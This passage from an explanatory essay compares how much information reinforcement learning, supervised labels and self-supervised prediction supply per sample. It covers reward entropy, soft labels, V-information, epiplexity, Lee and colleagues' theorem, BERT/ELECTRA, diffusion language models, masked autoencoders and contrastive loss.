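The post explains the gap by comparing the log₂ N bits of a label with the one bit of a reward. For N = 100, that would make supervised learning only 6.6 times as efficient, while the measured factor is about 65. The entropy formula gives a closer estimate because a reward carries less than one bit on tasks the model usually fails. At a pass rate of 1/100, an attempt yields 0.08 bits, so collecting 6.6 bits would take about 80 attempts.

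### Bits per unit of computation

A one-token answer is the best case for RL because the reward comes right after that token. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and each takes computation, so Ord counted information per token generated. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and a version released in May that year used about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per episode and at most one bit of reward on average, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining supplied 3 bits per token, about 30,000 times as much.

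A reward supplies less information per token on longer tasks. In tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that each attempt required about a million tokens of output. Training on such tasks would supply less than one bit per million tokens, even though a reward carries the most information when the pass rate is one half.

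A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per episode, even though an episode of a million tokens can shift billions of weights, because the model wrote those tokens itself, using probabilities it already had. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) states that a model's sampled solutions contain no useful signal for improving at the task until someone adds the rewards. It gives the information from k attempts at one problem as k × H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of a single reward, so pass-or-fail rewards can supply at most k bits. The limit is lower still if only one final answer is correct. For example, four attempts with different answers have five possible results, since either one of the four is right or none is, and log₂ 5 is about 2.3 bits.

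Ord warned that all these figures are ceilings. They limit what a model could learn from a signal and don't say how much it does learn. The warning applies with particular force to pretraining, where most of the 3 bits never reach the weights. The model with 8 billion weights can keep at most about 0.002 bits per token. Setting that against 0.0001 bits of reward cuts the advantage of pretraining from 30,000 to about 20. On episodes of a million tokens it is still nearly 2,000. These are ratios between two upper limits, so neither is a measurement, but they show how much the size of the gap depends on which kind of bit one counts. (The count also treats all bits as equally useful, which they aren't.)

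### Why a constant handicap need not grow

If RL needs a fixed multiple of the computation that pretraining needs, it can still improve a model as much with each tenfold increase in computation. Suppose that every such increase improves a model by the same amount, and that RL needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to reach any given level. RL then starts four tenfold increases behind, but each further one brings the same improvement as in pretraining. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation, RL's line is parallel to pretraining's and lies to its right.

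The slope is lower only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, which happens when episodes get longer. In one DeepSeek training run, the average response grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total computation rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much computation allows only ten times as many steps. If performance improves with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is then half what it would be with episodes of constant length.

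A slope half as steep is a serious disadvantage, but a much smaller one than you would expect from a ratio of a million to one. Developers can reduce it by limiting the length of responses or by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time.

### Graded rewards and soft labels

The low count for RL also assumes that each episode ends in a single pass or fail. If a program is run on ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, there are eleven possible rewards, which can carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord noted that a reward stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits, but doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. The 32 bits are the storage size, and a reward that is always 0 or 1 carries at most one bit on average even when it is stored in 32. Scoring the steps within an episode would raise the maximum further.

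More bits can also make learning worse. In the number-memorizing experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* also tried a richer reward, based on how close each guess was. For N = 10 the network needed 7,004 episodes instead of 19, and for larger N it hadn't succeeded after 10,000. The post attributes this to the network settling on guesses that earned partial reward. This is a single toy task, so it doesn't prove much about graded rewards in general.

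Labels can be richer too. A soft label gives a probability for every class, for example 70% dog, 25% wolf and 5% coyote, where an ordinary "hard" label gives only the most likely one. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, counted the comparisons that each kind of label settles, such as whether an image is closer to "wolf" than to "coyote". Each comparison is a yes-or-no question, worth at most one bit. For n images spread evenly over k classes, the totals are

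hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

With one image from each of ten classes, hard labels determine 180 comparisons and soft labels determine 900. With one image from each of 1,000 classes, hard labels determine about 2 million and soft labels about 999 million, 500 times as many.

These comparisons overlap, because an image closer to "dog" than to "wolf", and closer to "wolf" than to "coyote", must also be closer to "dog" than to "coyote". The totals therefore overstate the number of independent bits. A complete ranking of 1,000 classes can carry at most about 8,500 bits, which is still about 850 times the entropy of a hard label. LeCun's 10-bit label was therefore only the low end of supervised learning, consistent with his range of 10 to 10,000 bits.

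Sucholutsky and colleagues found that soft labels help most when there are few images per class. With many images per class, soft and hard labels scale similarly as the dataset grows, and hard labels take much less time to collect. They assumed that a person needs about k times as long to give a probability for each of k classes as to name one.

A trained network can produce soft labels without that labor. For text, a teacher model can give a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position of an attempt, including attempts that another model wrote. The information then grows with the length of the attempt, as it does in pretraining. *SRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method of this kind, reports that learning from a teacher matches RL with a single final reward in 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. A speedup proportional to the number of bits would have been in the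 thousands for an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

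## Whether the additional bits are useful

A picture made of random pixels holds as much information as any picture of its size can. If each color value in a 128 × 128 picture is equally likely to be any of 256 levels, the picture's entropy equals its raw size, 393,216 bits. Yet a network could train on a million such pictures and learn nothing, because no pixel helps predict any other. Its surprisal would be 8 bits per color value on the last picture, the same as on the first.

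Premise 4 of the argument was that a network acquires features useful for other tasks by learning to predict its input. This depends on the input, since a network wouldn't acquire such features by learning to predict random pixels. Much of the information in photographs and text is also noise, such as the grain of a camera sensor or the exact position of every blade of grass, and a count of bits doesn't separate the noise from the rest.

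### Ten bits in a photograph

Graves and Ranzato, who counted the bits in ImageNet, warned in the same tutorial that "not all bits are created equal". A model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data, depends far more on low-level detail, such as correlations between neighboring pixels, than on what the picture shows. Giving a model the class of each photograph before it predicts the pixels can save, on average, at most the entropy of the label, which is about 10 bits out of as many as 393,216. The model would save as many bits by predicting each color value 0.0002 bits better.

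*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) reports an experiment on ImageNet photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, where the class label carries about 0.003 bits per color value. Giving the network the label made little difference to the likelihood it assigned to the photographs, but the pictures it generated looked much better.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a thought experiment in which a model samples from an excellent model of photographs 1% of the time and produces white noise the other 99%. This mixture gives every photograph at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its surprisal is higher by at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, per picture. Two ordinary models can differ by thousands of bits on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, so the mixture would score close to the excellent model on likelihood.

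The limit is 10 bits because the mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either. However many bits a photograph contains, at most 10 are relevant to naming its ImageNet class. Some of the others are useful for other tasks, such as locating the dog in the picture. The additional bits can also help a network learn how to get from pixels to a class, since the label doesn't contain that information.

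Graves and Ranzato drew a further conclusion from the same arithmetic. If a model compresses each photograph separately, stating the class costs 10 bits and saves 10 bits, so there is nothing to gain from it. They compared this with picking strings of 100 characters at random from an encyclopedia and asking whether to attach the title of the article to each one. For a single string it is hardly worth it, whereas for a whole article one title helps to predict every sentence. *Associative Compression Networks for Representation Learning* (2018) makes the same point: a high-level concept is worth encoding when many pieces of data share it. If we sort ImageNet by class and state each class once, the classes cost about 10,000 bits in total, compared with 12.8 million bits for labeling every photograph. (The saving comes from giving up the original order of the photographs, which nobody needs.)

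One reason to expect text to be a better source of useful information than separate photographs is that a page keeps to its subject for hundreds of tokens. A model that identifies the subject early can use it to predict every later token.

### Information that a limited learner can use

Entropy and mutual information come from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which puts no limit on the receiver's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they look like noise to anyone else.

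A linear probe predicts a label such as "dog" far more accurately from good features than from raw pixels, even though features computed from the pixels can't contain more information about the label. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no calculation on an input can increase its mutual information with a label. Mutual information therefore doesn't explain why representation learning helps.

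Xu and colleagues' solution is to specify what the learner can do. Let V be a family of predictors, for example all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V can reach when it predicts Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach after seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

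I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X is two coin flips, a and b, written as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The flips determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If V contains only predictors that base their probability on a weighted sum of a and b, the best one gives Y = 1 a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product ab to the sum as a third feature raises the usable information to 1 bit without any new data, because a + b − 2ab always equals Y.

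A linear probe measures roughly this quantity, with linear classifiers as V. Features can hold a lot of information about a label in a form that no linear predictor can use (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026). For example, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained a network on speech without labels, then used its frozen features to predict which of 41 phones (speech sounds) a recording contained at each moment. A linear classifier was right 64.6% of the time, and a classifier with one hidden layer was right 72.5% of the time.

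V-information explains why features can be worth computing, and researchers can estimate it from a sample of data with a known margin of error. But it requires a target variable Y, so someone has to choose the later task before measuring how useful the data is, whereas pretraining is meant to prepare a model for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues, whose estimate from the loss curve served above to measure what a model retains, proposed a measure that needs no task. Consider all programs that give a probability to a dataset and run within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimizes this total:

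length of the program in bits + average surprisal of the data under the program

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with that time limit can find. The remaining surprisal is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that learner.

For a black video, the best program is very short and leaves no surprisal, so epiplexity and entropy are both close to zero. For random pixels, the best program is also very short, because it only has to make every value equally likely and a longer program would do no better. The epiplexity is therefore tiny, and nearly all the information is entropy. For a large set of photographs, the best program is longer because it encodes regularities such as edges, fur and faces, each of which saves more bits across the set than it takes to write down.

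A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer sequence that no feasible test can tell from coin flips. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit sequence, the Shannon entropy of the sequence is only 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, keep the one that matches the start of the sequence and predict the rest perfectly, but a learner with a realistic limit can do no better than guess each bit. Building one seed into the learner doesn't help, because the definition averages over all possible seeds.

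Finzi and colleagues proved this intuition correct for any secure generator and any learner whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. For such a learner, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full million bits, and the epiplexity is at most a small constant.

They then estimated epiplexity by training networks. One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates every cell at once, based on its own color and the colors of its two neighbors. They trained a language model to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the model soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, it made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, the loss kept falling during training, and the epiplexity was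 high. The rules are almost equally short, so the length of the program that generates data is a poor measure of how much a network can learn from it.

In another experiment, some models trained on chess games from Lichess with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the final position first. Both orders contain the same information in Shannon's sense, but the second makes the task much harder. Working out the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while reconstructing the moves from the position requires some understanding of how games develop. The harder order had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. Despite their higher loss, the models trained in that order solved chess puzzles about as well as the others after fine-tuning, and were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

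Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small photographs, using the same number of tokens of each. Text had the highest epiplexity and photographs had the lowest, although the photographs contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random to the models. The researchers then extrapolated from published scaling laws to a trillion tokens. They estimated that text would still have the highest epiplexity and that video would have even less structure than still images at the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other.

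The estimate for video counts against LeCun's cake analogy, in which video is the richest source because of its raw size. But the estimate applies to models that predict small pieces of the picture, and the epiplexity rose a lot when the images went through a tokenizer that discards some of the fine detail. A video clip also has far more tokens than a sentence, so video would compare better with text per clip than per token.

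### Whether more structure means better features

As Finzi and colleagues stated, epiplexity doesn't depend on any later task, so it can't guarantee that the structure a network learns will be useful for one. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the link between epiplexity and transfer as largely untested until then.

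Su and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and tested the models on seven tasks without further training. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy (0.88), but with only five models the correlation just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also built a method that chooses training text to maximize epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, it raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method.

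*PRECOCIAL* (2026) covers a larger sample of 26 programs that generate artificial data. For each program, a network trained on the program's output and then briefly on real text. The more epiplexity the artificial data had, the better the network predicted real text afterward (a rank correlation of 0.64). The entropy that the network couldn't remove made no difference. This supports the distinction between structure and noise, since only structure predicted how well the training transferred. But epiplexity was worse at ranking similar programs. In two of three searches for a good program, the final program gave better results than an earlier candidate with more epiplexity.

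Data with more total structure can also yield less useful features. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) compares two artificial datasets that each combine a background pattern with a small clue that determines a label. Dataset A has a rich, highly regular background and contains the clue in 10% of its sequences, while dataset B has a simpler background and contains the clue in 95%. Networks predicted A better, so a score based on compression ranked it first in all three runs. On new data with a changed background, however, features learned from B classified better in two of the three runs. Li used the networks' loss as the score instead of epiplexity, so this is a counterexample to the general assumption that more regularity means better features.

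Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, found a similar gap in a formula that approximates epiplexity for image features. They proved that two sets of features can get the same score even though a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly with one and does no better than chance with the other.

However much structure the data has, prediction will help with a task only if that structure is related to the task.

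### When prediction provably helps

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, proved a theorem about this relation. They split each input into a visible part X₁ and a hidden part X₂, and Y is the label for a later task, with k classes. The theorem requires that, once the class is known, the visible part gives no further information about the hidden part. It also requires the hidden part's average to differ enough between classes that (slightly simplified) no class's average is a blend of the others.

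The best prediction of the hidden part is then

prediction from x₁ = sum over classes y of P(y | x₁) × (average hidden part for class y)

Under the first condition, the last factor does not depend on x₁. x₁ therefore affects the prediction only through the class probabilities, so a network that predicts the hidden part well must in effect have computed those probabilities. The second condition lets a linear formula recover them from the prediction. A linear classifier trained on these predictions therefore needs only on the order of k labeled examples, however complicated the relationship between pixels and class may be.

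The falling cup makes a small example. As before, the chance of breaking is 0.9 for glass and 0.1 for plastic. A network watches the first half of each clip and predicts whether the cup will break in the second half. Suppose that nothing else visible in the first half affects breakage. If a cup's shine makes it 75% likely to be glass, the best prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. In general,

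predicted chance of breaking = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(glass | first half)

The network was never trained on labels for "glass", but its output is the probability of glass on a different scale. A linear classifier has to learn just two constants to convert the output into that probability, which takes a few labeled clips.

The target in this example carries at most 1 bit per clip, no more than a pass-or-fail reward. It works because the material of the cup explains the outcome. (The network may still need a great many clips to learn what glass looks like, but they don't need labels.)

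### When the condition fails

The second condition would not hold if glass and plastic cups broke equally often. The network's best possible prediction would then be the same for every clip, so its output would contain no information about the material.

The first condition fails if something else in the first half affects the outcome. Suppose the height of the table matters as well, with these chances of breaking:

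| | High table | Low table |
|---|---|---|
| Glass cup | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Plastic cup | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The best prediction is now 0.5 for both a glass cup on a low table and a plastic cup on a high one. A classifier whose only input is this prediction can't tell the two cups apart, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

A richer target solves the problem. Let the network also predict how fast the cup is moving when it lands, which is 3 meters per second from the low table and 4 from the high one. The predicted speed reveals the height, and subtracting the effect of the height leaves the material:

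P(glass | first half) = (predicted chance of breaking − 0.1 − 0.4 × (predicted speed − 3)) ÷ 0.4

This is linear again, so a linear classifier can find it. Lee and colleagues' general theorem allows for hidden causes such as the height of the table. If such a cause has m possible values, the target must contain at least k × m numbers. This is a reason to predict a large part of the input, because a larger target can separate more causes. But extra numbers help only if they reflect different causes, so even a million bits of camera noise would not help.

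Exact independence is rare, as Lee and colleagues admit, so they also derived a limit on the error when it holds only approximately. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

error ≤ σ²d/n + ε²/β² + δ²/β²

The first term depends on the number n of labeled examples, the label noise σ² and the number d of values in the target. In the second term, ε measures how strongly the two parts still depend on each other once the class and the other causes are known. The third contains δ, the network's error in predicting the hidden part. The second and third terms are larger when β is small, that is, when the hidden part is only weakly related to the label. More labels reduce only the first term.

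The formula helps explain why some ways of hiding part of an input work better than others. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a network predicts the colors of a landscape from a gray version. Knowing that the picture shows a desert, a forest or the sea explains most of the color, so ε is small. Filling in the front of a building is harder, because the label "building" doesn't determine the architectural style or the position of the windows. A single missing pixel is an even worse target for learning about classes, because its neighbors nearly determine it in much the same way whether the picture shows a dog or a truck.

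The usefulness of the features learned by van den Oord and colleagues' speech network depended on how far ahead it predicted. The network was trained to pick out the true features of later moments in a recording from a set of alternatives. When it predicted up to 20 milliseconds ahead, a linear classifier on its features identified 28.5% of phones, hardly more than the 27.6% for an untrained network. Predicting up to 120 milliseconds ahead raised this to 64.6%, and predicting further ahead gave no improvement. The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of signals over short intervals, which lets a network predict the next moment without identifying the sound. Over longer intervals, its features have to capture something that both moments share, such as the phone or the speaker.

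Text can come close to the ideal case. In a standard statistical model of documents, each document mixes a few of k topics, and every word depends only on the mixture, so the two halves of a document are independent given the mixture. Lee and colleagues proved that a network that predicts the second half's words from the first half's needs only about k labeled documents to learn a task that depends linearly on the topics. Real documents also have grammar and word order, which this model ignores.

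Other guarantees start from different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that a method that learns matching features for both halves of an input doesn't require independence if either half alone almost determines the label and the halves don't have too many other strong correlations. They also cite results for language models later used to classify sentences. All of these theorems assume that the label is related to the data in a specified way, so none of them establishes premise 4, that one network's features will be useful for tasks in general.

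### After the easy regularities

The opposite view is that a good enough predictor will learn whatever is useful, even from low-level detail. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model must infer from the evidence who did it.

If a detective novel has eight equally likely suspects, the culprit's name carries 3 bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens at 3 bits each carries 300,000 bits, so solving the crime saves 0.001% of the total, an even smaller share than the class of an ImageNet photograph. But the share of total bits may be the wrong comparison, because noise pushes a network's weights in no consistent direction, and a regularity stops affecting them once the network has learned it. As the network learns spelling, grammar and common phrases, difficult inferences make up a growing share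 of what it can still learn. The 10 bits of an image's class could become important in the same way after a network has learned edges and textures.

Finzi and colleagues' experiments offer some support. In their chess experiment, the two orders gave the same epiplexity when the models had little computing power, probably because the models learned only surface statistics that both orders share. With more computation, the harder order gave higher epiplexity.

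In another test, a model received a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another, with some entries missing, and then had to predict a sequence generated from the full table. It first learned to use the entries it had, and later also learned to estimate the missing ones from the part of the sequence it had already seen. Prediction had taught the model a skill that the program generating the data didn't need, because that program had the full table.

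Such inferences can require a great deal of computation. When Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton, the model had to infer which starting rows were consistent with the data it was given. It succeeded when few cells were hidden, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

Better prediction doesn't always come from richer knowledge, either. Under rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more about the moving shapes as their computing power grew. Above a certain level of computing power, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, apparently because they had found the simple rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual, because no realistic amount of computation would let a model predict a photograph or a novel by simulating the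 physics of the world that produced it.

The compression view is plausible for text because each token carries only a few bits and developers have enough computing power to train models on the surface patterns. It is weaker for pixels. A network with enough capacity might eventually learn everything that helps to predict a photograph, including what the objects are, but the theory doesn't specify how much computation that would take. Graves and Ranzato added that even when a model has learned the underlying structure, it isn't always clear how to access it for another task. A model may use information about dogs to predict an image well, yet represent that information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

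## What is predicted: words, pixels or learned features

A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no network can list every possible picture. LeCun and Misra gave this as the main reason self-supervised learning worked for text before it worked for images. When a sentence about the savanna is missing an animal, a model might put 50% on "lion", 30% on "cheetah" and the rest on other words. A video that is missing its second half has infinitely many plausible continuations. Researchers have therefore tried different targets for pictures, ranging from almost a million bits down to about twelve.

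### Next words and missing words

GPT and most other large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn by predicting the next token. A 512-token text gives such a model 511 predictions to make, which together carry about 1,500 bits at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token.

To train Google's BERT (2018), a program picks about 15% of the tokens in a text at random and replaces most of them with a mask marker. The network then predicts the original tokens from the words on both sides. In a text of 512 tokens, only about 77 count toward the loss. At 3 bits each, they would carry about 230 bits, and probably fewer, because a token is usually easier to predict when the words after it are visible too.

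In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT wastes the 85% of tokens it doesn't predict. They noted that this isn't obvious, because the network still uses those tokens as context. In their method, a small network fills masked positions with plausible words, so "the lion chases the antelope" might become "the lion chases the zebra". The main network then classifies every token as original or replaced. If the small network happens to restore the right word, that token counts as original. After training, the researchers keep only the main network.

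A yes-or-no target carries at most one bit. The average is lower here because at least 85% of the tokens are original. If 15% are replacements, the entropy is 0.61 bits per token, so a 512-token text supplies at most about 310 bits.

To find out where the improvement over BERT came from, Clark and colleagues also trained versions that changed only part of the method. They fine-tuned each one on GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding:

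| Training task | Tokens that count toward the loss | Target | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15% | Original word | 82.2 |
| BERT with plausible words instead of mask markers | 15% | Original word | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA on the selected tokens only | 15% | Yes or no | 82.4 |
| Original word at every position | All | Original word | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | All | Yes or no | 85.0 |

Computing the loss on every token raised the score by 1.9 points when the target was a word and by 2.6 when it was yes or no, so the amount of signal per text matters. But at the same positions, predicting the word worked no better than predicting yes or no, so the word's extra bits didn't improve the features.

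Each score is the median of ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network, so it doesn't reflect how much the result would vary if pretraining were repeated. ELECTRA's 0.7-point lead over the last word-predicting version is therefore weak evidence that yes-or-no targets are better, though it is fairly good evidence that they aren't much worse.

Making the task harder didn't always help. ELECTRA worked best when the small network that produces replacement words was between a quarter and half the size of the main network. Clark and colleagues suspect that a stronger small network produces such convincing replacements that the main network uses its weights to model the small network instead of the language.

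### More passes over the same text

An autoregressive model must solve the same prediction problems every time it trains on a text. After enough passes, it starts to memorize the text, and its predictions on new text get worse.

Masked diffusion models write by starting with nothing but masks and filling them in over several steps. In training, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% for each text, hides that share of the tokens and trains the network to predict them from the rest. On the next pass it hides different tokens, so the same text gives the network a new problem. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage over autoregressive models by counting. A sequence of L tokens has 2^L possible masking patterns, but only L beginnings for an autoregressive model to continue. Ten tokens give 1,024 patterns and 10 beginnings,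 though the network learns much the same thing from many of the patterns.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on small collections of text. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 5.4 bits per token on new text after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 5.1 bits after 500 passes and was still improving. The researchers estimate that repeated text is almost as good as fresh text for about 100 passes when training a diffusion model, but only about 4 when training an autoregressive one. Ni and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on half a billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

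The new prediction tasks let the network extract more of the information in the text, even though the text contains no more on the five-hundredth pass than on the first. The model learns more per token, but this takes a great deal of computation. When Prabhudesai and colleagues compared the models after a single pass, the autoregressive model had a loss of 10.2 bits and the diffusion model 15.4, hardly better than guessing among the 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary.

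The gain may not require diffusion. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. On six language tests, the autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. An autoregressive model that had random tokens hidden from its input averaged 48.0%, which closed almost all of the gap. Dropout is an old technique that switches off random units during training, and an autoregressive model with 10% dropout in some of its layers averaged 51.3%.

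Ni and colleagues had found that noise of this kind helps autoregressive models but doesn't close the gap with diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no benefit from hiding input tokens, but they brought the autoregressive model close to diffusion by training it to predict the tokens in 16 different orders. The studies used different amounts of text and added the noise in different ways, which may explain the disagreement. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the autoregressive model began to overfit after 14,000 training steps while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000, but the diffusion model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't settle the disagreement.

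*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that variety is what matters. A small autoregressive model did best after 16 passes over 75 million tokens and then got steadily worse. When the researchers replaced 5% of the input tokens with random ones, reversed half of the texts and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead than the next, it kept improving for 68 passes and its best loss was 0.3 bits per token lower. Some kinds of variety didn't help. Rearranging texts so that the middle came last didn't delay overfitting, and training the model to predict a token chosen with equal probability from the next five gave no improvement.

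Diffusion also needs less extra computation than researchers thought. A widely quoted estimate was that it takes 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same loss in a single pass over the data. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* and got a factor of 17.8 with the older scoring method. That method tests a diffusion model on random token orders that it never uses when it writes, and gives only an upper limit on the surprisal. The factor was 12.8 when they scored the model in the order it does use. It fell to 3.0 when the model worked through the text from left to right in blocks of four tokens and used diffusion only within each block. Much of the reduction therefore came from making diffusion more like next-token prediction.

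### Hidden patches of a photograph

A masked autoencoder applies BERT's idea to pictures. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, describe how it works:

1. Cut a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide.
2. Hide 75% of them, chosen at random, which leaves 49.
3. Pass the visible patches through a large network, the encoder, which computes features.
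4. Give those features to a smaller network, the decoder, which predicts the color values of the 147 hidden patches.
5. Score the prediction by its squared error on the hidden patches, and adjust both networks.

After training, only the encoder is needed. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values, so the decoder predicts

147 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 112,896 numbers

At 8 bits each, the predicted pixel values have a raw size of about 900,000 bits. LeCun had this kind of target in mind when he said that prediction supplies millions of bits per sample.

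BERT hides 15% of its tokens, but hiding so little of a photograph would make the task too easy. In "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners", Kaiming He and colleagues argue that people pack a lot of meaning into each word, while a missing patch of sky or fur can often be filled in from its neighbors without recognizing what the picture shows. Hiding more of the picture makes this harder. The accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 54.6% at the worst masking rate to 73.5% when 75% of the image was hidden.

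He and colleagues also varied how they chose the hidden patches, and their results show that the same number of bits can be more or less useful. In each case, 75% of the patches were hidden and the network had to predict 112,896 numbers. The linear probe reached 73.5% when the hidden patches were random, 66.0% when the network kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, and 63.9% when it lost large blocks. A regular grid leaves a visible patch close to every gap, which makes the task too easy, whereas a large missing block may be too hard to guess from what remains.

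Pixel prediction also affects where the network stores what it has learned. A linear probe reached 65.5% accuracy with a one-layer decoder and 73.5% with an eight-layer decoder. He and colleagues argue that the last layers before the output specialize in reconstructing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow, the encoder has to do some of that work, and its features become less useful for recognizing objects. After fine-tuning, the two versions differed by only 0.1 points, so both encoders had learned the information, but it was harder for a linear classifier to extract from the one trained with the shallow decoder.

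### Why predicted futures are blurred

Suppose a falling cup is equally likely to bounce left or right. A certain pixel on the left will be white (255) if the cup lands there and black (0) if it doesn't. A network that has to give one number for this pixel can guess either value or something in between:

| Guess | Squared error if the cup is there | Squared error if it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
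| 0 | 65,025 | 0 | 32,512 |
| 255 | 0 | 65,025 | 32,512 |
| 127.5 | 16,256 | 16,256 | 16,256 |

If a cup is equally likely to appear on the left or right of a picture, a network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes. For a pixel that will be either black or white, predicting gray halves the expected error compared with guessing one color, although the pixel will never be gray. Across the whole picture, this produces two faint cups, one on each side. With more possible outcomes, the average becomes a blur. A language model avoids this because it can divide its probability between "left" and "right" without having to predict a word halfway between them.

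Blurry predictions are a bigger problem for generating video than for learning features. In Lee and colleagues' theorem, the average of the hidden part carries the class probabilities, so predicting a blurred average can still require good features. Blur does become a problem for features when situations that need to be told apart have the same average. A cup that is equally likely to bounce left or right has the same average future as one that always splits in two, at least in a picture with one pixel on each side.

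LeCun and Misra went further and suggested that there may never be a good way to represent probabilities over all possible video frames, which is too strong as a general claim about pictures. PixelCNN predicts one color value at a time. Each value has only 256 levels, so the model can give each level a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the values that appear in a picture gives the probability of the whole picture. But such a model still uses nearly all of its bits to encode fine detail.

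In *Energy-Based Learning*, slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2021) drew a practical conclusion: "no reconstruction, joint embedding". Joint embedding means turning both parts of the input into features and comparing the features.

### Finding the matching picture

Contrastive learning trains a network to pick a match from a set of candidates instead of reconstructing its input. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) describes SimCLR, one of the best-known versions. The training program makes two altered views of each photograph in a batch by cropping it at random, distorting its colors and blurring it. The network computes features for every view. Given one view of a dog, it has to find the other view of the same photograph among all the views in the batch.

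The usual loss for this task is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues used for their speech network. Let x be the first view, y₁ its true partner and y₂ to y_K the wrong candidates. The network gives each pair a score s, which is higher when the features are more similar. The loss is

−log₂ [ e^s(x, y₁) ÷ (e^s(x, y₁) + e^s(x, y₂) + … + e^s(x, y_K)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right candidate, so the loss is that candidate's surprisal. If e^s is 5 for the right candidate and 1 for each of three others, its probability is 5/8 and the loss is 0.68 bits.

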